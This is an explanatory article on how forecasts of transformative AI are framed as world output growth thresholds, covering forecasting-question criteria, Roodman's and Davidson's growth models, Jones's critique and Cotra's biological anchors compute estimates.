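# Forecasts of transformative AI that are settled by world output growth

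## World output, growth rates and how a forecasting question is settled

Some forecasts of transformative artificial intelligence (AI) are stated as forecasts of economic growth. Forecasters estimate whether, or when, world output will grow by 15% or 30% in a single year, or double within four years. Normal growth is about 3% a year. The reasoning is that AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution should show up in economic statistics. Economists, tournament forecasters, users of prediction websites and a few people betting their own money have all made numerical forecasts of this kind.

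Forecasts of very fast world growth range from a few percent to more than half. In a 2022 tournament, reported by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which held it, superforecasters (people with a measured record of accuracy in earlier tournaments) gave a median probability of 2.75% that world output would ever exceed its earlier peak by 15% before 2100. The experts' median was 19%. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) gave a probability of at least 10% that AI would drive growth of 30% a year this century. A statistical model by his colleague David Roodman, discussed in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, gives a 50% chance of growth that fast by 2043. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the 174 forecasters on *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020)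 gave a 58% chance of a year of 30% growth. Oddly, the lowest of these figures is for the 15% threshold, which is easier to reach than 30%.

Even forecasts from one website's users can look inconsistent. On Metaculus, the median date for world output first passing 130% of its earlier peak was January 2055. On another question, listed beside Matthew_Barnett (2020), *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?*, the median for the fastest single year of growth in the whole century was 11.2%. Anyone who thinks a 30% jump is more likely than not by 2055 should expect growth in the century's fastest year to reach 30%. Different people answered the two questions (114 on the date, 51 on the fastest year), which may fully explain the inconsistency. The spread in these forecasts comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from people answering different questions, and separating the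 two requires some vocabulary.

### World output and real growth

Gross world product (GWP), or world output, is the total value of the final goods and services that the world produces in a year. Davidson suggests thinking of it either as the sum of everything people buy, from food to haircuts, with each item weighted by its value, or as the number of people multiplied by their average income. The two agree because money spent on a good or service becomes somebody's income. Some forecasting questions refer to world GDP and others to the combined gross national product of all countries, but in principle the totals are the same because imports and exports cancel worldwide.

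Growth here always means real growth, which excludes price changes. If every price doubled while production stayed the same, the money value of output would double but real output would not change. Statisticians remove price changes by valuing each year's production at the prices of a fixed base year. The World Bank's *GDP growth (annual %)* series, for instance, uses constant local currency for each country. Davidson puts average world growth since 1900 at about 3% a year. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

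### Transformative AI, and why forecasters turned to growth

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term did not originally specify a growth rate. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he was writing for (now Coefficient Giving), wanted a term that described the size of AI's effect and left open what the AI would be like, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. His more detailed definition covers AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It also covers AI that could take over most of the world's full-time jobs, as they stood in 2016, at about the cost of human workers. Like the broader definition, it includes AI-centered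 technology that drives the transition itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people took the phrase to mean something much smaller than intended, like the "4th industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death or either world war did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared several definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and still found it far from obvious what would count as a change "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution.

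A growth rate puts a number on that comparison. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" in a 2020 draft report for AI that drives world output to grow by roughly 20–30% a year. Cotra also defined it as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in world growth, assuming people use it everywhere it would be profitable. Kokotajlo quotes that second definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* and says it seems to be the standard one, though he thinks GDP is overrated as a measure. The tournament's organizers used a lower threshold in a follow-up survey, defining transformative AI as any scenario in which a year's output exceeds 115% of the highest earlier year's. Their definition doesn't mention AI. Because the threshold varies, a probability of "transformative AI" means little unless the reader knows which growth rate its author had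 in mind.

Growth is attractive as a test mostly for practical reasons. Statistical agencies already publish the figures, and nobody has to decide whether a machine has general intelligence or understands anything. The test also works the same way whether the growth comes from one very capable system or from thousands of narrow ones.

The same motive appears in the debate over "takeoff", the passage of AI from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had sorted takeoffs by duration, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that it remained unclear what counted as a takeoff at all. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on output, in which a takeoff is slow if the world completes a four-year doubling of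 output before its first one-year doubling. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018) turned this test into a forecasting question, and the forecast from 221 predictions was a 57% chance that the four-year doubling would come first.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Since some thresholds are yearly rates and others are doublings, it helps to be able to convert between them. If output grows at a rate g each year, then after t years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^t. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

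t = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 | 1.3 |
| 7.2% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 18.9% | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Davidson calls growth of 30% a year, ten times the present rate, "explosive", and many later questions and bets use the same threshold. As an illustration, he notes that the first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000 and that some 3.5 billion people used smartphones by 2021. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken about four years.

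The conversion assumes steady growth. If output grows by 30% in one year and by 3% in each of the next three, it ends 42% higher, far short of a doubling. If it grows by 19% a year for four years, it doubles without any single year reaching 30%. A forecaster could therefore consistently think either event, 30% growth in one year or a doubling in four, more likely than the other.

### The parts of a resolution criterion

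A resolution criterion is the written rule that decides whether a question ends in yes or no, or with which date. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a question on Manifold, where users trade on outcomes in play money, has a fairly complete one. It defines GWP and requires that GWP in some year before 2027 exceed 130% of the highest GWP of any earlier year. In its example, the record stands at $100 trillion at the end of 2025, so output in 2026 must pass $130 trillion. The figures must be adjusted for inflation and come from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or another highly credible institution, and the question's author may reject figures that seem unreliable.

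Other question writers have made other choices on nearly every one of these points:

- The size of the change. The tournament used 15%. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) uses 25%, timed against the arrival of AGI, or artificial general intelligence.
- The baseline, which can be the year before or the highest earlier year. On the World Bank's purchasing-power figures, which value each country's output by what money buys there, world output fell by 2.8% in 2020 and rose by 6.5% in 2021. Measured against the 2019 peak, the 2021 rise was only 3.5%. A previous-peak rule of this sort stops a mere recovery from counting as growth: output that fell by a fifth and then climbed all the way back would show a 25% year without setting a record.
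- The length of the window. The Metaculus user WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, accepts any four-year stretch before 2050, and 92 forecasters stood at 43%. The Manifold market *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* has one fixed decade, starting when its author opened it. A tenfold rise in ten years takes an average of 25.9% every year, and traders gave it 10%.
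- The deadline. Manifold has versions of its 30% question that are alike except for the closing year. The one ending before 2027 stood at 3%, the one ending before 2035 at 25% and the one ending before 2043 at 45%, though each had its own few dozen traders at most.
- The region. In *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* a single country is enough, provided it has more than two million people and scores above 0.80 on the Human Development Index.
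- Total output or output per person. RyanBeck (2022), in *What will world real GDP growth per capita be*, chose the latter. In 2025 total output grew by about 3.4% on the World Bank's purchasing-power figures and output per person by about 2.4%, the difference being population growth.
- The data source, including what happens when two respectable institutions disagree.
- Whether AI must be the cause. Most of these criteria contain no such condition, so a 30% year would count whatever brought it about. The developed-country market does require AI to be responsible, which means that somebody will have to separate AI's share of growth from everything else.
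- Who judges. On the Manifold question it is the author. This sounds like a formality until one pictures a world growing by 28% or 32%, with the statistics under revision.

### Conditional forecasts, and probabilities versus dates

The 58% figure from Metaculus is a conditional forecast. It assumes that human-level AI has arrived and concerns growth in the fifteen years after that. An unconditional forecast assumes nothing. The two are linked by a standard identity:

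P(growth) = P(AI) × P(growth given AI) + P(no AI) × P(growth given no AI)

Davidson's estimate uses the first half of this identity. He gives a probability above 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough for growth to ramp up to 30% by 2100, and a probability above one third that explosive growth follows if it does. Multiplying the two gives his "at least 10%". He doesn't need the second half of the identity because his claim concerns only growth that AI drives. His one third assumes that AI arrives in time, so someone who compared it with another forecaster's unconditional 10% would be reporting a disagreement that may not exist.

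Metaculus users give the economist Bryan Caplan an 85% chance of winning a bet against 30% growth, according to Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024). Under the terms in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan loses if output exceeds 130% of its previous peak by January 1, 2043, so the unconditional chance of such a jump is 15%. Leaving aside growth without AI, this is consistent with the 58% forecast conditional on human-level AI if such AI has roughly a one-in-four chance of arriving soon enough for the growth to appear before 2043. The condition does not explain all the differences between forecasts, however, since Manifold's traders put the unconditional chance of the same event by the same date at 45%.

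Predicted growth rates also depend on the conditions forecasters are asked to assume. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) asked five groups, including economists, about the United States, and the median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. For a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, the economists' figure was 3.5% by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Both figures are growth rates rather than probabilities, so they don't show how likely forecasters think much faster growth is. Someone whose median is 2.5% may still see a small chance of 30%.

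Forecasts also differ in whether they give a probability by a date or a median date. Both can be read from a curve showing the chance that the event has happened by each year. A probability by 2043 is the height of the curve at 2043, and a median date is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. For the first year in which world output exceeds 130% of its earlier peak, the pooled Metaculus forecast crossed 25% in December 2035, 50% in January 2055 and 75% in 2123. The median of 2055 leaves out the one-in-four chance that the jump comes within about a decade and the one-in-four chance that it comes after 2123 or never. At 2043, the same curve is between 25% and 50%, well above the 15% that users of the same site gave when the question was about Caplan's bet.

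Some forecasts have no median date at all. The superforecasters' curve has climbed to only 2.75% by 2100, and nothing in that figure indicates when, if ever, it would reach 50%. (The word "median" also has a second use here. In the tournament results it refers to the middle forecaster's probability, not to a year.)

### Kinds of evidence

The forecasts use different methods. Extrapolation from historical data can show whether a jump in growth would continue a past pattern or break one, but the answer depends heavily on the period chosen. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy contrasts 150 years of steady growth of about 2% a year in income per person in the richest economies with 10,000 years over which world growth sped up. Economic models can show what would follow if AI could replace human workers, but they do not by themselves give a date for such AI. Estimates of the computing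 power it would need do give a date, but do not establish how the AI would affect output.

The remaining evidence is people's judgments. A survey can establish what a profession believes only on the questions it includes. In the expert survey that Davidson consulted, every respondent was 90% sure that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year to 2100, but no question dealt with explosive growth, and the questionnaire did not mention advanced AI. Tournaments include forecasters with measured track records, but those records cover questions that ran for months or a few years, not eighty years. Forecasting platforms show how opinion changes from month to month among the people who choose to take part. A bet records odds that two people accepted with money at stake, which gives a rough limit on what each of them believes.

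## Forecasts drawn from the long history of world output

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years each. Most long-range projections leave out this speed-up because they start from data after 1900, when growth was already fast. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used data going back twelve thousand years, and the 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043 comes from his model. His colleague Tom Davidson then wrote a report on how much to trust such extrapolations.

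### A growth rate that rises with output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds on a simple growth law:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

In this model, world output Y grows at the rate sY^B, where s and B are constants. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s and output grows exponentially. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as output grows. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

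Any B above zero sends output to infinity in finite time. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes 20 years, the ones after it take about 14, 9 and 6 years, and the whole endless series fits into about 63 years. The exact solution, from a starting output Y₀, is:

Y(t) = (Y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

Output becomes infinite when the bracket shrinks to zero, at t = 1/(Bg), where g is the growth rate at the start. The date therefore depends only on B and the economy's current growth rate.

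Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues noticed this in 1960. They fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population and, evidently as a joke, dated the moment of infinite population to Friday, November 13, 2026. Population soon stopped following that curve. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, when Roodman wrote *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account of the work.

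Roodman preferred output to population because he thought it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is a guessed population of 4 million multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 per person. It ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

The equation follows from textbook growth models if every input to production, including technology, grows through reinvestment. In Roodman's worked example, an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, each input then rises from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36.

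Technology can drive runaway growth because any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a drill or a field. Standard models avoid this by assuming that technology and the labor force grow at fixed rates set outside the model, so their steady growth comes largely from that assumption.

### What randomness adds

Roodman added random shocks at every moment to his model because history does not follow a smooth curve. A shock changes output, and the new level of output changes all later growth. He simulated alternative histories from the same starting point. Of the first twenty, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while some had not exploded by 5000 CE.

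He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but it made almost no difference. Starting from output in 2019, the median year in which output diverges is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never diverges is about 1 in 10^69. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy gives the model's median for the first year of 30% growth as slightly earlier, 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

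A figure like 1 in 10^69 should be treated with suspicion, because it allows for chance events and errors in the estimated constants but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman takes the divergence as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might spike or collapse, and does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, output in the model crashed instead of exploding.

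The random version is also easier to test. Roodman refitted it to the data before a given date, simulated later output, and checked where actual output fell among the simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 fell above the 90th percentile, so the model underpredicted the growth of the industrial era. The four observations from 1990 to 2019 all fell at low percentiles.

Those recent misses are much of the reason the model's 2043 date is so early. The model predicted that growth would speed up to a median of 7% by 2020, but actual growth had been running at about 3%. Under the formula 1/(Bg), a rate of 7% makes output diverge in about 26 years, in the mid-2040s, while a rate of 3% makes it diverge in about 61 years, around 2080.

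Davidson built a variant to deal with this. He divided history into periods in which output grew by 60%, recorded how the growth rate changed from each period to the next, and projected forward from the actual current rate by drawing at random from those changes. The results, in the Open Philanthropy report, are much later and much less certain:

| Extrapolation | Median first year of 30% growth | Spread |
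|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | 2043 | 80% range 2034–2065 |
| Davidson's variant | 2082 | 80% range 2035–2870 |
| Davidson's variant, with less weight on older data | 2093 | 10% chance by 2036, 15% chance of never |

He thinks the variant overcorrects because it treats any period of slow growth as the new normal, and he expects some return to the longer trend. Still, this defensible change to the method moved the median by about forty years and the upper end of the range by eight centuries.

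### How much the ancient figures matter

Roodman's forecast relies on estimates of output for periods such as 5000 BCE, when nobody measured it, but errors in those estimates seem to matter little. When he set the estimates at the extremes of their margins of error, the median date moved by less than five years. This result is less reassuring about the theory, because growth was certainly much slower in the distant past, and any model of this kind will project acceleration if it is given slow growth in the past and fast growth in the present.

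It is harder to tell whether the growth rate rose gradually all along or stayed roughly flat until about 1500 and then made one slow jump. Davidson concedes that the data are too poor to rule out a flat growth rate from 5000 BCE to 1600. The researcher Ben Garfinkel favored the single jump. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested and rejected B = 1, a growth rate proportional to output, when the important question was whether B is above zero. Roodman is right about the equation, since a B of 0.55 is enough for output to diverge. But a single jump between 1500 and 1900 could also produce a positive estimate of B, and it would give no reason to expect another jump.

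The choice of starting date matters too. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% with data from 1300 onward, but not with data from 1600 onward. Roodman's own fit to a million years of data implied a 98% chance that civilization would eventually collapse. Davidson responds in the Open Philanthropy report that ideas could not spread far before language, and capital could not accumulate before people settled. This seems reasonable, but accepting it means accepting that the rules of growth have changed at least once, and skeptics believe they changed again around 1900.

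### Davidson's three stories

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely world output is to grow by more than 30% a year by 2100. Open Philanthropy was already using high estimates for transformative AI, including Ajeya Cotra's, and he wanted to know whether economics gave good reason to dismiss them.

Davidson sorts the possible answers into "stories". The standard story extends the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries, and includes views in which growth slows a lot or rises to about 4%. The explosive growth story extends the acceleration of world output. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, so the next tenfold rise might take decades. Davidson leans toward the standard story for the near future, since its data are newer and better, and gives the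 explosive story more weight for later periods.

The ignorance story is for people who distrust both of the other stories. It holds that we don't really understand why growth sped up in the past, so we can't confidently rule out its speeding up again. Davidson gives this argument some weight, and it is hard to dispute, but it doesn't provide a probability or a date. The economist Robin Hanson tried to estimate a date from past jumps in growth. He modeled history as a series of exponential phases and tentatively projected that another would begin by 2100, with output doubling every two weeks or less. Davidson responds that there have been too few jumps to reveal a pattern in their timing.

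### The ideas feedback loop

To get beyond ignorance, Davidson needs to explain why growth accelerated. He favors a feedback loop in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas. As an illustration, he supposes that every 100 new ideas, such as better farming techniques, allow the population to double. A small population might take 3,000 years to come up with 100 ideas. The resulting larger population might need 1,000 years for the next 100, and the one after that might need 300.

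Some evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their initial populations. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 120. But five regions is a small sample, and Davidson lists other explanations for the ranking as a topic for further research.

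The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose. More output then made people richer instead of increasing the population. On the theory Davidson finds most plausible, growth then settled at a steady rate because exponential growth in the number of researchers roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

This is his answer to the most natural objection, that income per person in the leading economies has shown no acceleration for 120 years. He takes the objection seriously. World output had grown only 5.4-fold during its slowdown since 1970, while the leading economies had grown 10- to 15-fold since 1900 without speeding up, which is a lot of growth without acceleration to attribute to bad luck. But if the loop broke in 1880, we should expect steady growth afterward. A rival explanation is that research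 ran into sharply diminishing returns. In the growth models that Davidson examined for Open Philanthropy, however, growth would have continued to accelerate if population had kept responding to output, even with the steep diminishing returns that economists measure in twentieth-century data. He remains unsure, and the models were partly designed to fit the history they explain.

Accepting this answer would undermine Roodman's forecast, because his theory assumes that more output still produces more people. If that stopped in 1880, his equation no longer describes the world economy, and his 2043 date applies only to a world in which it never stopped.

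AI could restore this feedback loop. Davidson imagines robots that can do any job a human can, at lower cost. Part of output then goes into building more of them, and the loop becomes ideas → more output → more AI systems → more ideas. For this to happen, AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. The date of explosive growth then depends mainly on when such AI arrives, and output figures going back to 10,000 BCE provide no evidence of when that will be.

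### Benjamin Jones's review

Open Philanthropy published several reviews of the report. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones praised the report's balance and clarity. He thought 30% growth very unlikely but declined to give a probability.

He objected first to reasoning from ratios. A rise in growth from 0.3% to 3% is tenfold, but if ancient growth was 0.03% the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero the ratio is infinite. The only firmly established increase is about three percentage points, far less than the 27 or so needed to reach 30%. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth and would have been wrong. He also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, which would exclude the absurd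 ratios. Both replies are reasons not to rule out 30% growth, but neither makes it likely.

Jones also considered what such growth would involve. Twenty-five years at 30% would multiply income about 700-fold (he rounds it to 1,000), whereas American income today is about 100 times the starvation threshold. New technology on that scale would require replacing most existing equipment, and the owners of that equipment would resist, as would workers whose skills were about to become worthless. Davidson pointed out that much early progress had gone into feeding more people, so comparing incomes understates that progress. He also thought resistance would not prevent such growth if even one region allowed full automation, because other regions would copy it or its economy would come to dominate world output.

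He also suggested a route that needs less new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, against a world average of about $10,000, and bringing everyone up to that level in 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year. Jones was unpersuaded. Poor countries already fail to adopt existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would fix those problems. Davidson answered that skilled labor is also scarce in poor countries and that AI could supply it.

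Jones and Davidson's most useful disagreement was over bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet farming has shrunk from about half of economic output to a couple of percent, because goods that become cheap to produce end up as a small share of output. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30% a year, but overall growth has not accelerated. Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold increase, using what he took to be a standard value for how easily one task substitutes for another.

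How much this matters depends on the criterion. A fourfold increase is enough for about five years of growth at 30%, and a 50% increase for about a year and a half. Either gain could satisfy a question about a single year if it came quickly enough, but neither could sustain 30% growth for decades. By the end of the exchange, Jones had moved some way toward this distinction. He found 30% growth more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, but considered sustained growth at that rate very extreme.

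### How Davidson reached his probabilities

Davidson's published conclusion gave a probability of at least 10% to explosive growth driven by AI, and at least 25% to growth so slow that by 2100 the world economy doubles only about every 50 years, or grows about 1.4% a year. The slow case follows from the same theory as the fast one. If ideas keep getting harder to find and population growth tails off, the number of researchers cannot keep rising as before, and without AI to replace them, progress slows. His central estimates were higher, at about 25% for explosive growth and 40% for the slow case.

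An appendix to the Open Philanthropy report shows how he got a similar central figure, about 30%, for explosive growth. He started with a 45% chance that by 2080 AI would be able to do anything a top human worker can do remotely. To get that number, he combined Cotra's estimates with surveys of AI researchers and his own earlier work. He gave Cotra's framework 70% of the weight but used a figure nearer her low-end estimate than her best guess.

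He next asked whether AI that could replace workers would tend to produce explosive growth if no unexpected bottleneck got in the way. He had about 80% confidence in theories that explain growth by new ideas. He raised this to 90% because some rival theories give the same result, then cut it back to 80% in case no existing theory applies to such a world. Finally he put 25% on a bottleneck preventing explosive growth, after what he described as very little research on the question. The calculation is:

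0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.27

A 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI brings the total to about 28%, which he rounded up to 30%.

None of these inputs comes out of a growth model. Davidson calls the probabilities "not at all robust" and says that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. If asked directly for the chance of explosive growth given the AI, he would have said about 75%, but his steps imply 60%. Writing the steps down does let critics see which step they disagree with. For example, someone who shares Jones's view of bottlenecks and raises the probability of bottlenecks from 25% to 90% gets a total of about 5%, with the estimates about AI unchanged.

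The appendix also uses a stricter criterion than the rest of the report. It defines explosive growth as output per person growing by more than 30% a year for more than ten years, in a period beginning before 2100. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output per person about fourteenfold. A single year of 30% growth in total output is a much easier criterion to meet, so the same reasoning should give it a higher probability, perhaps considerably higher for anyone who expects a short boom ended by bottlenecks.

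### Extrapolation and a dated threshold

Long-run data are useful against the claim that 30% growth is impossible because it has never happened. Growth has exceeded its previous range before, by large multiples. The data are far less useful for choosing between 2043, 2093 and never.

If growth stays at 3% and B remains 0.55, the formula 1/(Bg) puts infinite output about 61 years away, whether it is applied in 2026 or in 2036. The date in a forecast that starts from current growth therefore gets a year later every year until growth picks up. A forecast that largely ignores current growth, such as Roodman's, keeps its date but fits the data less and less well.

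To assess forecasts with nearer deadlines, Davidson looked for early signs of explosive growth in economic data. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed seven tests of whether the United States was approaching a growth explosion driven by information technology, using measures such as productivity, wages and capital's share of income. On data up to 2014, five tests gave evidence against an approaching explosion. The other two showed movement toward one, but so slowly that extending their trends gave a date around 2100. The Open Philanthropy report treats these results as a reason to lower the probability of explosive growth by 2040, but not by much for the second half of the century, because nobody knows how many years before an explosion such signs would appear.

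## The biological anchors report and its growth definition

Davidson based his 45% chance of worker-replacing AI by 2080 largely on Ajeya Cotra's draft report, which estimated when a developer could afford to train a sufficiently capable AI system. Cotra estimated the computation needed from biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the processing power of the human brain. In 2020 she put the chance that enough computation would be affordable at about 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Readers can easily mistake these figures for the chances of 20–30% growth in world output, because she defined her target by its effect on growth.

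### The definition

Cotra's draft report on biological anchors defines transformative AI as software with "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory" as the Industrial Revolution (quoted in Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that with her tenfold acceleration in growth, an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half years.

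Doubling every two and a half years means growth of about 32% a year, just above the 20–30% in Davidson's version of Cotra's definition. Elsewhere in the draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) describes a model trained in 2020 that would double the economy by about 2024, which averages 19% a year if the doubling takes four full years. These differences hardly matter for a philanthropist's planning, but they would determine how a forecasting question with a 30% threshold resolves.

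The comparison with the Industrial Revolution does not by itself require any of these rates, because world output nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, growing only about 1.3% a year. Cotra's definition treats the Industrial Revolution as an acceleration and applies a similar acceleration to today's growth.

Her definition assumes the software is used wherever it would be profitable, so it describes the growth the software could cause, whether or not that growth occurs. If governments banned the software, growth might stay at 3%, but the software would still be transformative by this definition. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson reasoned that strong evidence for 3% growth until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century, but that follows only if the definition requires the growth to happen.

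### From the brain to a training budget

The growth target affects what the AI must be able to do. Cotra considered two ways a single model trained in 2020 could speed up growth tenfold. It could automate so many jobs that large parts of the economy began almost at once to run at AI's faster working speed. Or it could speed up research much more than tenfold, so that some other technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing, arrived within a couple of years and raised growth. She thought that either way the model would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does. The human brain shows that such learning is possible, so she used it as a guide to the computation required.

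The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Cotra's formula for training is:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for someone reading). P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values. K·P^α is the number of examples it takes to set them, with K and α estimated from existing models and machine learning theory. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that plays StarCraft might wait ten minutes for the game to end.

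Cotra tried the formula on a modest goal, a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do. With a horizon of one hour, 10^11 operations per subjective second, 3 billion parameters, K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, training would take about 2 × 10^25 operations. That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, and she was not surprised that nobody had trained such a model.

A transformative model needs a much larger F. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is about 10^15 operations a second, which assumes that each synapse fires about once a second and performs one to ten operations each time. She divided this by ten because she thought a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a brain, then multiplied it by a hundred because she thought human designs tend to be about that much less efficient than nature's, which gives 10^16 operations a second.

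H could be anything from a second to several years, and she called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She also considered anchors that use the human genome, a single lifetime of learning and the whole of animal evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the draft, lists the weight she gave to each:

| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP, using 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
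| One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after about 30 seconds | 10^31 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 20% |
| All animal brains' computation since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
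| More than any of these | | 10% |

World growth appears in these estimates only once, in an objection to the lifetime anchor, and not as a forecast. If that anchor were right, a company could quite possibly have trained a transformative model in 2020 for between $30 million and $1 billion. World growth would then have jumped straight from about 3% to about 30%. Cotra doubted that progress would be so abrupt, or that rich companies would have overlooked such a profitable investment. These are sensible reasons to give the anchor a low weight.

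The rest of the calculation covers when the required computation becomes affordable. The report assumes that better algorithms halve the computation required every two or three years, up to a limit that differs by anchor. Cotra told Filan she had "basically made up" those limits. The report also assumes that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling a millionfold. The most anyone would spend on one training run starts at about $1 billion and doubles roughly every two years until around 2050, when it reaches a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

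A simplified calculation shows roughly where the 2050 figure comes from. Suppose computation per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms both double every two and a half years from 2020 to 2050, a gain of about 4,000 times each. One dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so $1 trillion would buy about 4 × 10^32 in 2050. With better algorithms, these would be worth nearly 2 × 10^36 operations using 2020 methods. That is more than the medians of four of the anchors, which have a combined weight of 60%, and less than the medians of the other two. Each anchor is a wide probability distribution, so some of that 60% would still be unaffordable and some of the remaining 40% would be affordable.

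Cotra's full calculation gives a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded her median date to 2050. The inputs were provisional, and in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the draft, she called the estimates "very much in flux". By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. Some superforecasters' inputs, put through the same model, give about 20% by 2050.

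### A growth rate with no equation behind it

None of these steps calculates world output. GDP appears only in the ceiling on spending, and the calculation includes no increase in GDP from AI. If Cotra had set her target at 15% growth, or at 50%, the calculation would give no way to adjust the date. Epoch AI suspects that she would have used the same anchors with somewhat different definitions, and that the anchors largely determine her forecast.

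Cotra judged how capability would affect growth before she estimated the computation required. In the interview with Filan, she described a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She believed that such a system would be transformative if someone trained it today, and that a much less capable one would not be. She may well be right, and economic models can test her belief, but the computation estimates provide no evidence for it. Someone who shares Jones's view of bottlenecks could accept every figure in the table and still expect world growth to stay far below 20%.

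The definition does not specify what the AI is, so for her own forecast Cotra pictured a single trained model with copies in use everywhere. She told Filan that several specialized systems might together transform the economy sooner, and that a shortage of suitable training data might cause delay.

### Between affordable training and recorded growth

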